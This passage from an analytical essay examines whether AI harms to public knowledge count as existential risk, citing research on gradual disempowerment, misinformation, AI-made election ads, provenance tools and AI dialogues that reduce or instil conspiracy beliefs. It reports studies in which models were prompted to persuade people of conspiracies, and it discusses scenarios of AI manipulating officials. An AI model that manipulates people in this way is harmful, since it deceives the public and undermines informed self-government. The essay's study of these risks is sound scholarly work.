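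In this scenario, something else starts the disaster, and damaged public knowledge mainly stops people from cooperating afterward. That is plausible, but it makes the scenario partly about risk factors, because wars and engineered pathogens could threaten humanity without any gradual decline beforehand.

The trigger in Kasirzadeh's story is also a blackout across three continents, which would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society, whereas the hypothesis holds that a modest shock could bring down a weakened one. To show that accumulated damage matters, someone would have to argue that a society with trustworthy news and stable employment would recover from the same attack. Kasirzadeh makes this easy to imagine but does not demonstrate it.

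Ord's definition of existential catastrophe appears to exclude such a process. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he reserves the term "catastrophe" for one decisive event, the moment at which humanity failed, and does not apply it to a series of events that are disastrous only when added together. But Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also includes a triggering event and a point of no return. Ord could call that point the catastrophe and treat the years of decline as risk factors. They would then disagree mainly about where to look for the causes.

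That disagreement affects what governments should do. If the danger comes from one superintelligent system, governments should control the few organisations able to build it, much as they control nuclear materials. If it comes from many ordinary systems, Kasirzadeh thinks governments need a network of bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

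### Would the damage keep accumulating?

Damage accumulates only if people cause it faster than they repair it. Suppose AI does 3 points of damage to society each year, on an invented scale, and people repair 30 per cent of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 10 points, where yearly repairs equal the new damage. If people repair only 10 per cent a year, it levels off at 30 points.

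Suppose that society collapses at 25 points. With the higher rate of repair, only a sudden shock of 15 points or more could cause collapse. If the rate of repair then drops to 10 per cent, society reaches the threshold in 14 years even without a shock, and towards the end a very small shock would be enough. This is the most convincing reason to connect accumulative risk with public knowledge, since people are unlikely to repair a problem if they can't agree that it exists.

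In the same example, society never collapses in either case if the threshold is 35 points instead of 25. Kasirzadeh does not say where the real threshold lies, but suggests that researchers could look for it by combining risk assessments, historical evidence, expert opinion and continuous monitoring. Without a threshold, the hypothesis is very hard to test, because its defenders can always reply that a surviving society has not yet reached its limit. Kasirzadeh acknowledges part of this problem and calls for simulations and a search for early warning signs.

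People may also repair more of the damage than these scenarios assume. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual catastrophe treat society as passive and include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and institutions have little in common, so he thinks a single, smooth worldwide decline is unlikely.

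This criticism is mostly fair, though Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries. Jedlička himself expects that resistance could also lead to violent conflict between supporters and opponents of AI, and a weakened society might not withstand that shock.

Past recoveries are another reason for doubt. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945, yet all of these societies recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that past collapses are a poor guide because the modern world is so tightly connected. Her example is COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere within months. But the same connections helped scientists share data and companies distribute vaccines, and the world economy was growing again by 2021. COVID-19 therefore shows how quickly a shock can spread, but it gives little reason to think that people could not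 recover from one.

The historical record is biased. Germany and Japan rebuilt with help from countries that were still functioning, and after a worldwide collapse there might be none. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias, which means judging a danger only by those who survived it. Humanity has recovered from every past disaster, but nobody would be here to study the record if it hadn't.

Even so, the collapse would have to be permanent to count as existential, and Kasirzadeh says least about this step. She writes that recovery would be extremely difficult and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but she doesn't explain what would stop survivors of a worldwide blackout from rebuilding over the next thousand years. They would still have farmland, tools and libraries. A ruined climate or a lingering engineered disease might stop them, but poor public knowledge alone probably would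 not, since they could relearn which crops grow and which wells are safe.

Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told, so a vivid account of 2040 should not raise anyone's estimate of the risk by much. The hypothesis could still be true, because many other combinations of harms could have the same result. A later paper, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), describes its own scenario as an illustration and "not evidence". It argues more modestly that people may neglect harms from the repeated daily use of chatbots because a single dramatic disaster is easier to imagine. That could well be true even if those harms never come close to ending civilisation.

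### Losing influence without a takeover

Humanity might also lose control of its future without a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies have served human needs partly because they could not run without people. Employers needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both had reasons to keep people reasonably content. If AI can do all this work, those reasons weaken, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

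Their argument about culture is the one most closely related to information control. Until now, ideas have spread because people noticed them, liked them and passed them on. This gave people some protection, since a belief that quickly ruined everyone who held it would run out of believers. The protection was never perfect, as the history of wars and cults shows. It could become much weaker in the following way:

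1. AI systems produce more and more of the articles, songs, arguments and companionship that people enjoy, because they do it cheaply and well.
2. Other AI systems choose what to recommend, and discuss it with the audience.
3. Ideas then succeed according to what these systems produce and promote, for example whatever keeps people watching, and depend less on whether they are good for anyone.
4. People raised on this culture vote, shop and bring up children accordingly, which gives the systems still more influence.

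Public knowledge can get worse without anyone lying. A newspaper owner who replaces a columnist with a cheaper AI system is making a reasonable decision, and so is a reader who prefers the new column. The harm comes from millions of such decisions made separately. Unlike in propaganda, no ruler chooses the message, and there may be nobody to overthrow.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but they may still live comfortably, perhaps better than they do now. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer protect their own interests. Jedlička notes that their paper compares people in the more extreme version to cattle on an industrial farm.

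Cultural change alone would probably not kill people on a large scale. The path to extinction also involves the economy and the state, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to reinforce the cultural change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. If machines then did all the profitable work, and the government depended on them for revenue and policing, it would have little reason to reserve land, food or energy for the unemployed, and humanity could die out.

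This argument is about incentives, and no measured trend supports its conclusion. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of it, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, as a position paper, which defends a view and need not report an experiment. The argument's weakest claim is that the loss of influence would be irreversible. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and governments can tax machines and share out the proceeds. Some countries might also keep people in charge and show others that it can work, much as freer countries undermined the Soviet Union by example.

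Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries that kept people in charge might fall behind those that did not. According to Jedlička, their paper also assumes that AI-equipped security forces could hold off a revolution. Both answers depend on how far the process has gone. A government that still relies on human soldiers and taxpayers has to listen to them, so people would have their best chance of reversing the decline early, but life would still be comfortable then and few would see any reason to try.

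## Can societies adapt, and can AI improve what people know?

Whether public knowledge keeps getting worse depends on how quickly AI damages it and how quickly people repair it. Some researchers expect the damage to be small. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are "overblown". Hugo Mercier is a cognitive scientist who doubts that people are gullible, and Felix Simon and Sacha Altay study news and misinformation. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) applied the argument to elections.

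### Demand and attention

They mainly argue that people's demand for misinformation, and the time they have to read it, limit its effect far more than the supply does. False stories already cost almost nothing to make, and most have no effect because no one notices them. AI can produce more of these stories, but it doesn't give people more time to read them.

Simon, Altay and Mercier cite studies in which the average internet user saw very little misinformation. A small group of very active users consumed most of it, and people who distrust institutions or feel strongly about a political party were more likely to seek it out. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which also suggests that demand for misinformation matters more than its supply.

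AI might still make falsehoods more convincing, but it can also help honest journalists, and people read far more reliable news than false news. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that misinformation would gain overall only if AI improved its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. For example, if someone reads 98 reliable stories for every two false ones, and AI makes the reliable ones 1 per cent more convincing, it would have to make the false ones 49 per cent more convincing to cancel the benefit.

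This estimate depends on what counts as misinformation. In the study of vaccine posts on Facebook, accurate but misleading stories did far more damage than the falsehoods fact-checkers had flagged, and a count of false stories would leave out the misleading ones. The estimate also treats every falsehood as equally harmful, although a forged message during a bank run or a military crisis could do more harm than thousands of others.

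Simon and Altay add that even expensive campaigns barely change votes. A pooled analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections, and nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. A third team removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no detectable effect on their knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

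Those experiments tested conventional campaigning, which differs from a chatbot that argues back. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier thought it unproven that AI could persuade people better by adapting to them, and they considered chatbots that form relationships with users too speculative to discuss. Chatbots have since moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, so the researchers' doubts about persuasion look weaker. Their point about attention has held up better. When a chatbot had to wait for a natural chance to mention basic income, eight weeks of attempted persuasion had almost no effect.

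People also receive some information without looking for it. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, but twice that share had already received election details from an AI summary above their search results. Demand explains less about what people read when a search engine puts the answer in front of them. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competing news outlets, so it may not apply where a government can shut those outlets down.

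### What happened in elections

Nearly half the world's people had a chance to vote in 2023 and 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results, though some commentators had predicted an AI disaster. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire did receive calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting. In Indonesia, the Golkar party used AI to make a video of the dead dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates, and his son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency. In the American election, PolitiFact concluded that AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation, and that people mostly relied on older tricks such as misrepresented photographs.

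In a harder case, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election in December 2024, after the first round, because intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. The campaign seems to have relied more on networks of accounts than on AI. But the annulment shows that suspected manipulation can lead a court to annul an election even when nobody knows how many votes it changed.

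The American midterms of November 2026 were a tougher test because AI video had improved and campaigns used it openly. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated adverts backed by $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Spending finally reached $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), and groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran 90 per cent of the adverts.

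The adverts do not seem to have worked. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans lost races up and down the ballot, and that the Democrat James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. Talarico had used the fakes in his own campaign. In one advert he walked among television sets playing the attacks on him, and another carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI", according to Shuham (2026) in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*.

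This is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a small one. Nobody randomly assigned the adverts, and Talarico might have won by more without them. The spending does support the argument about attention, because AI made the adverts cheap to produce but campaigns still had to pay for people to see them. The $187 million was also little more than 1 per cent of the more than $15 billion that American campaigns and their supporters spent in the 2024 cycle.

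The adverts may have damaged trust more than they affected the vote, according to experts in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026). Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said much the same in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). His main worry is that people will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

Warnings about AI could add to this problem. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, who recognised false news well but rejected too much true news. In March 2026, 85 per cent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). If such expectations make people doubt everything, an accurate warning about fakes could leave them worse informed.

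### Signatures, detectors, notes and known sources

A digital signature can record where an image came from. The camera or editing program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The best-known system, Content Credentials, also keeps a history of edits.

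The signature shows where the file came from, but the picture can still mislead. A photograph of a staged scene or a genuine photograph with a false caption still has a valid signature. Most honest pictures have no signature, so a missing one is little evidence that a picture is fake. A whistleblower may not want a camera that identifies its owner. The signatures also rely on cryptography, and AI companies announced new weaknesses in it in December 2026.

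The signed record of a file's origin often disappears before anyone can check it. In October 2025, *Washington Post* reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. Signatures are therefore more useful to an editor or a judge who can ask for the original file than to someone scrolling through a feed.

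Detection tools, by contrast, look for signs that a file is fake. Some search for statistical traces of AI, and others for a watermark, a hidden pattern that an AI company adds to everything its model produces. When the governor of Texas posted an image of what appeared to be a female Talarico, Google's Gemini found that Google AI had made or edited most or all of it, PolitiFact reported. But a watermark helps only if the forger uses a model that adds one.

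Without a watermark, detection is much less reliable. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). For text, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that detection models did significantly worse on misinformation written by AI than on misinformation written by people. The AI's text also tended to meet the usual criteria for a trustworthy source, since it included evidence and stated its limitations. Newer detectors may be better, but forgers can test their work on the same detectors before publishing it. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told Xinhua that people already get past moderation by changing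 a post slightly each time until a version gets through.

Laws can require advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and at least 29 American states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign adverts. But Ridout and Franz (2026) found in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that the rules vary so much that many adverts disclose nothing. One deepfake of Talarico was labelled "AI-generated" in small type in a corner, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Even a clear label may not undo the harm. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that people can know a video is fake and still think worse of the person in it.

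The Express Tribune reports that X and Meta have replaced professional fact-checking with notes from users. On X, volunteers write a short correction to a misleading post, and other volunteers rate it. X publishes the note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, so one political side can't easily push through its own corrections.

Notes work well once they appear, but they usually appear late. Slaughter and colleagues, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), studied about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed notes, comparing posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. A note cut further reposts by about 46 per cent, but it cut reposts over the whole life of a post by only about 12 per cent, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. On the most divisive subjects,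 volunteers may never agree on a note. Volunteers also need reliable sources to cite, including the work of the professionals they have replaced.

Most people get their news from a few outlets they already know. Simon and Altay argue that this makes a flood of fakes from unknown accounts much less dangerous. An outlet that used AI to mislead its readers could lose the trust it depends on if its rivals exposed it.

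This protection is weak where no trusted outlet covers a subject, or where the state owns all of them. It also depends on outlets checking what they publish. The Iranian operation that posed as seven journalists got nearly 100 articles into real publications. If a chatbot becomes the source people trust, others will try to influence its answers. American campaign groups already track AI models' answers about candidates and the sources cited in them. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," one strategist told *The Atlantic*, according to Xinhua.

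### Conversations that reduce false beliefs

AI can also change people's minds for the better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that theory over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded after two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

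The duration is surprising because most of the effect of other persuasive conversations fades within months. This effect may last because a good answer to someone's own evidence removes their reason for the belief, whereas an argument about tax policy competes with whatever the person hears next. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) notes that the AI knew obscure versions of the theories, and answers to them, that an ordinary friend or relative would not. The conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MKUltra experiments, so the AI was not simply making people doubt everything.

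Researchers have since extended the method. Simon and Altay list experiments in which conversations with AI reduced worries about the HPV vaccine, increased support for action on climate change and reduced prejudice towards undocumented immigrants. They also cite early evidence that the AI succeeds by giving people facts and answering their particular arguments. Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI and others that it was a human expert, and found no significant difference in how much the conversation reduced false beliefs.

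The same method can spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for the theory in some conversations and against it in others. A version without safeguards was as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it, and the standard version gave very similar results. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

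Two other results were more encouraging. A later conversation that corrected the falsehoods reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote a conspiracy theory. Requiring accuracy therefore favours the truth, but only if whoever controls the model insists on it. The correction also has to reach the person, which would be unlikely if the company or government that spread the falsehood also controlled the chatbot.

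Participants in these experiments were paid to talk, and a committed believer might never start such a conversation. Simon and Altay point out that many conspiracy theorists already dismiss Wikipedia as biased and will probably treat chatbots the same way. People also have limited attention for corrections, just as they do for lies. In the Brennan Center's tests, popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting were 92 to 95 per cent accurate in another audit, though less accurate in Spanish. But they also cite a Pew survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

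### Printing, radio and television

People have adapted to new media before, and Simon, Altay and Mercier see worries about AI as the latest in a long series of moral panics. But recovery in those earlier cases was often slow, and much of the harm came before it.

Gutenberg was printing by the 1450s. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook for finding and prosecuting witches, appeared in the 1480s and went through many editions. Over roughly the next three centuries, European courts executed perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft. Printed pamphlets also helped spread the religious disputes behind some of Europe's worst wars. Printing was only one cause of this violence, since people had persecuted heretics and fought over religion long before it. Printing also made modern science possible, but the first scientific journals did not appear until 1665, about two centuries after Gutenberg.

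Radio did harm faster. Adena and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) that radio reduced support for the Nazis while the Weimar government controlled it, then increased their support after Hitler took control in 1933. In Rwanda, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive a station inciting genocide with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10 per cent of participation in the killing, or some 51,000 perpetrators. In both countries, an army ended the propaganda before the public had learned to see through it.

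In the 1950s, producers of American television quiz shows secretly gave some contestants the answers. Former contestants exposed them, newspapers investigated, and in 1960 Congress made rigging a quiz show illegal. The deception ended within a few years because the producers could not silence the contestants or the press. In all these cases, recovery depended heavily on whether someone outside the propagandist's control could still speak or act.

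Three recoveries are also weak evidence that people will cope with something more dangerous. If each of these media had carried a one-in-five chance of ruining civilisation, people would still have had about an even chance of getting through all three. Survivorship bias affects this record, as it does the record of past disasters. AI also differs from earlier media because it can write pamphlets and answer a reader's objections, which a printing press cannot do. Societies may have less time to adjust, too. Spending on AI-generated political adverts in the United States grew more than 3,000-fold between one election cycle and the next.

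### Who gains more from better AI, and who pays

Better AI helps both liars and the people who correct them. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that AI-generated arguments on opposite sides will cancel out. That might leave an election result unchanged, but people would not necessarily be well informed. A voter who has heard slick falsehoods from both sides may end up believing neither, even when one is right.

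AI probably helps defenders most when they have records to check a claim against and enough time to check it. An AI system can compare a politician's statement with thousands of documents in minutes, and a correction written once can reach everyone who asks the same question. Attackers benefit most when a forgery only has to fool people for a few hours, such as on the eve of a vote or during a bank run. They can also try many versions and need only a few to succeed. If an attacker controls the chatbot, the news and the search results, better AI helps defenders very little, because their corrections never reach the audience.

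Cheaper AI does not solve the problem of getting people's attention, whether the aim is to inform them or mislead them. If a corrective conversation costs 10 cents to run but persuading someone to sit through it costs $4, making the AI ten times cheaper lowers the total only from $4.10 to $4.01. A company whose chatbot people already use every day avoids most of the cost of persuading them, so a few AI companies could do more than anyone else to correct false beliefs or spread them.

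Money may matter more than technology. A campaign or a hostile government pays for its own propaganda because it expects to benefit. Accurate public knowledge benefits everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so each person has a reason to let others pay for it. Economists call such knowledge a public good, and markets usually provide too little of it. Social media companies save money when volunteers do the work of professional fact-checkers. Bode and Groome describe research showing that local election officials, whom many voters rely on for the correct voting rules, often lack the staff, the skills or even the access to use AI tools well.

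Simon, Altay and Mercier credit the low level of misinformation in wealthy democracies to the work of journalists, fact-checkers and other experts, and they want to strengthen the institutions behind that work. Their reassurance therefore depends on someone continuing to pay for it. Governments could fund the work through taxes, or require AI and social media companies to contribute. Either arrangement would give the funder some influence over the people who check its claims. Public broadcasters in several countries have limited this influence with long-term funding and independent boards, but a government that wants to control them can still cut the budget or replace the board.

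## Should these harms count as existential?

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent and affect humanity as a whole. Most of the harms AI has done to public knowledge so far don't qualify, however many there are, because each affects one country or one group of users and people can repair it. They resemble a government's capture of its public broadcaster, which does real damage but which the next government can reverse. A chatbot that gives the wrong election date may cause some people to miss the vote, but its developer can correct the mistake before the next election. When Costello and colleagues used GPT-4o to talk people into a conspiracy theory, a second conversation undid the effect.

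The best reply is that people can change their minds and still be unable to undo the consequences of what they used to believe. If a forged message convinces a president that missiles are on their way, he may launch his own and learn the truth an hour later. Voters may regret electing a leader but be unable to vote him out because he has abolished elections.

Information control can also hide the need for repair, because people who have been successfully deceived don't know that anything is wrong. Victims of most other harms, such as floods, know they have been harmed. This concealment has limits, since a government can hide a famine in a distant province from the rest of the country, but the people who are starving will still know they are hungry.

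The reply holds only if someone can name the irreversible step. If AI made people distrust the news, a society could recover. It would be an existential catastrophe if that distrust grew until a world government could rule without elections forever, but each added part of that claim needs its own evidence.

### Extinction and dystopia under one name

Using "existential" for a permanent dictatorship as well as for extinction can confuse estimates of the risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a well-known survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI could result in "outcomes such as human extinction". People now call this figure "p(doom)", but it is not the chance that everyone dies, because the words "such as" allow for other outcomes too.

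Defenders of the broad definition reply that humanity would lose nearly all of its potential through either extinction or a permanent world dictatorship, and could not try again. It would be strange for a government to plan for extinction but not try to prevent such a dictatorship.

This is a good reason to worry about both outcomes, but it doesn't justify adding their probabilities together. Suppose, using invented figures, that a worldwide surveillance system would cut the risk of extinction from 3 per cent to 1 per cent and raise the risk of permanent dictatorship from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Total existential risk would fall from 4 per cent to 3 per cent. But someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be three times as bad as extinction should still oppose the system. If each percentage point of extinction risk counts as 1 unit of expected harm and each point of dictatorship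 risk counts as 3, the total would rise from 6 to 7.

People understandably disagree about whether dictatorship would be better or worse than extinction. Life under a dictatorship may still be worth living, or it may involve so much suffering that extinction would be better. Combining the two outcomes into a single total hides this disagreement, so writers can instead name the outcome they mean and estimate each one separately.

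### Counting the same danger twice

Information control usually does its worst damage by helping to cause something else. A forged missile warning, for example, is dangerous because real missiles could be launched in response. Critics can therefore argue that the risk should be attributed to the war, weapon or tyranny that information control assists.

They are right that counting these harms separately can inflate the total risk. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war is 1 per cent, and that forged information would set off the war in a fifth of those cases. Someone who lists "nuclear war, 1 per cent" and "information control, 0.2 per cent" and adds them gets 1.2 per cent, but the total is still 1 per cent because the first figure already includes the second.

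Information control may still deserve attention of its own, because people often prevent disasters by removing one of several causes. Suppose a drunk driver dies on an icy road, and would have survived if he had been sober or the road had been clear. The police can count his death as one that sobriety would have prevented, and the highways department can count it as one that gritting would have. Across a whole country, the two counts could add up to more than the number of people who died. Both would still be correct and useful, as long as nobody added them to get a death toll.

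The objection is weakest for tyranny. A world government that survives only because its subjects can't find one another or learn of any alternative would not be permanent without information control, whereas a missile can destroy a city whether or not anyone has lied about it. Information control is therefore part of what makes such a tyranny existential, though an estimate should still count the outcome only once.

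### Does the label distract from present harms?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The same year, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They argue that legislatures can pass only so many laws a year and that researchers have limited time and money. People also copy one another in choosing what to worry about, so one frightening possibility can crowd out less dramatic problems such as biased software and lost jobs.

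Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. By this reasoning, even the tiniest probability of an infinitely bad outcome matters more than everything else. They think people should reject this reasoning for AI, just as governments spend little on deflecting asteroids because a large impact is unlikely. They support some research into extinction risk and object only to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

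The comparison holds only if the probability is tiny. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 8 billion deaths amounts to 8 million deaths on average, which is reason to worry even without assuming infinite stakes. The dispute is therefore about whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate.

Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, mainly because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They argue that full automation would take a long time and that each step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. They also consider whether an AI could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. In response, they recommend working on today's AI scams and falsehoods, and training people to resist manipulation as companies train staff to resist phishing. This is sensible advice for dealing with strangers, but it offers much less protection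 against an AI adviser that has earned an official's trust over several years.

Although Richards and colleagues object to calling information control an existential risk, they still want more work on manipulation. They describe people misusing AI to manipulate other people as "perhaps foremost" among the real risks.

### Who benefits from the label?

Another version of the objection concerns motives. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that powerful companies promote the idea of human-level or superhuman AI to raise their own value. A company that builds AI and warns that it could escape control is sure to get attention from journalists, politicians and the public. Meanwhile, people may pay less attention to the company's market power or to police use of AI against vulnerable groups. Bareis and colleagues borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared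 with the suffering that already exists.

Bareis and colleagues base their argument on a review of academic papers on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and narrowed these to 81 peer-reviewed papers. Almost none discussed the chips, money, laws and politics that any future AI would depend on. Many gave numerical probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think make the estimates look more precise than they are.

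This is a fair criticism of the papers, and it also applies to some arguments about information control. A scenario in which an AI persuades a government to surrender power should explain who owns the AI, who pays for it and which laws restrict it. But leaving things out doesn't make an argument's conclusion false, and neither does the motive for making it, since people can profit from the fear of a real danger.

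The review is also limited as evidence on information control, because Bareis and colleagues were looking for papers about AI beyond human control. They say little about dictators who use obedient AI, or about a gradual decline in public knowledge. One paper they discuss does come close to these topics. Its author, Leggett, compares uncontrollable AI to the market economy, and argues that companies have already built a machine for manipulating individuals, with a return on capital as its only goal.

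Their account of American politics is also doubtful in places. They list the investor Marc Andreessen among the people who helped bring existential risk into policymaking, but he has publicly ridiculed the idea that AI will kill everyone.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction for the excitement and investment around AI, and rapid development may then have made people worry. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms. But it finds that companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms in their communications, because those harms affect their brands.

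### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument directly in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's risks.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of the usual standard of significance after correction for multiple hypotheses (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which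 could easily be chance.

Participants in every group worried more about present harms, including misinformation, than about existential ones. They thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and more likely to do so.

This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or fake news. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings and cannot attend to two problems at once as easily as a person can. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show how institutions set their agendas, spend money and direct regulators. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

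The evidence on institutions is mixed. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, five months after leading researchers and executives had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. At the British AI safety summit a few days later, however, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger. Funding for work on present harms continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But nobody knows what these governments and donors would have done without the debate about extinction.

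Calling these harms existential may also be a poor way to win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who want voters to care about AI manipulation might therefore do better to talk about companion apps that teenagers use every night.

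### Where the two kinds of work overlap

Work on present and extreme harms can support each other. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say their account of AI as a risk factor connects the two fields, and Kasirzadeh also tried to connect them. Richards and colleagues partly agree, since they expect research on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems to bring immediate benefits. A test that catches a chatbot pressuring lonely users to keep paying might also catch one pressuring an official. Rules that require several independent sources for a government decision would help against both ordinary error and a deceptive AI.

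Measures against existential harms only partly overlap with measures against other harms. Correcting a chatbot's answers about polling stations does not help prevent a world dictatorship, and protecting nuclear commanders from forgeries does not help someone who has lost his savings to a voice-cloning scam.

Sometimes the two aims conflict. Richards and colleagues point out that limiting the release of open AI models might make sense to someone who fears an AI beyond human control, but could make AI less transparent and help monopolies. This conflict is important for information control. If only two or three companies could offer capable chatbots, fewer criminals would have unrestricted models, but a government could more easily control what everyone hears.

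### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangers they will test for before releasing a model, so they have had to decide how seriously to take manipulation. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion.

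OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria, and it concluded that persuasion does not fit. It did not name the criterion that persuasion fails, but the evidence on AI persuasion suggests some candidates:

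- **Plausible**, meaning that someone can identify a path from the capability to severe harm. Persuasion probably passes, since falsehoods about a vaccine could cost thousands of lives in a pandemic.
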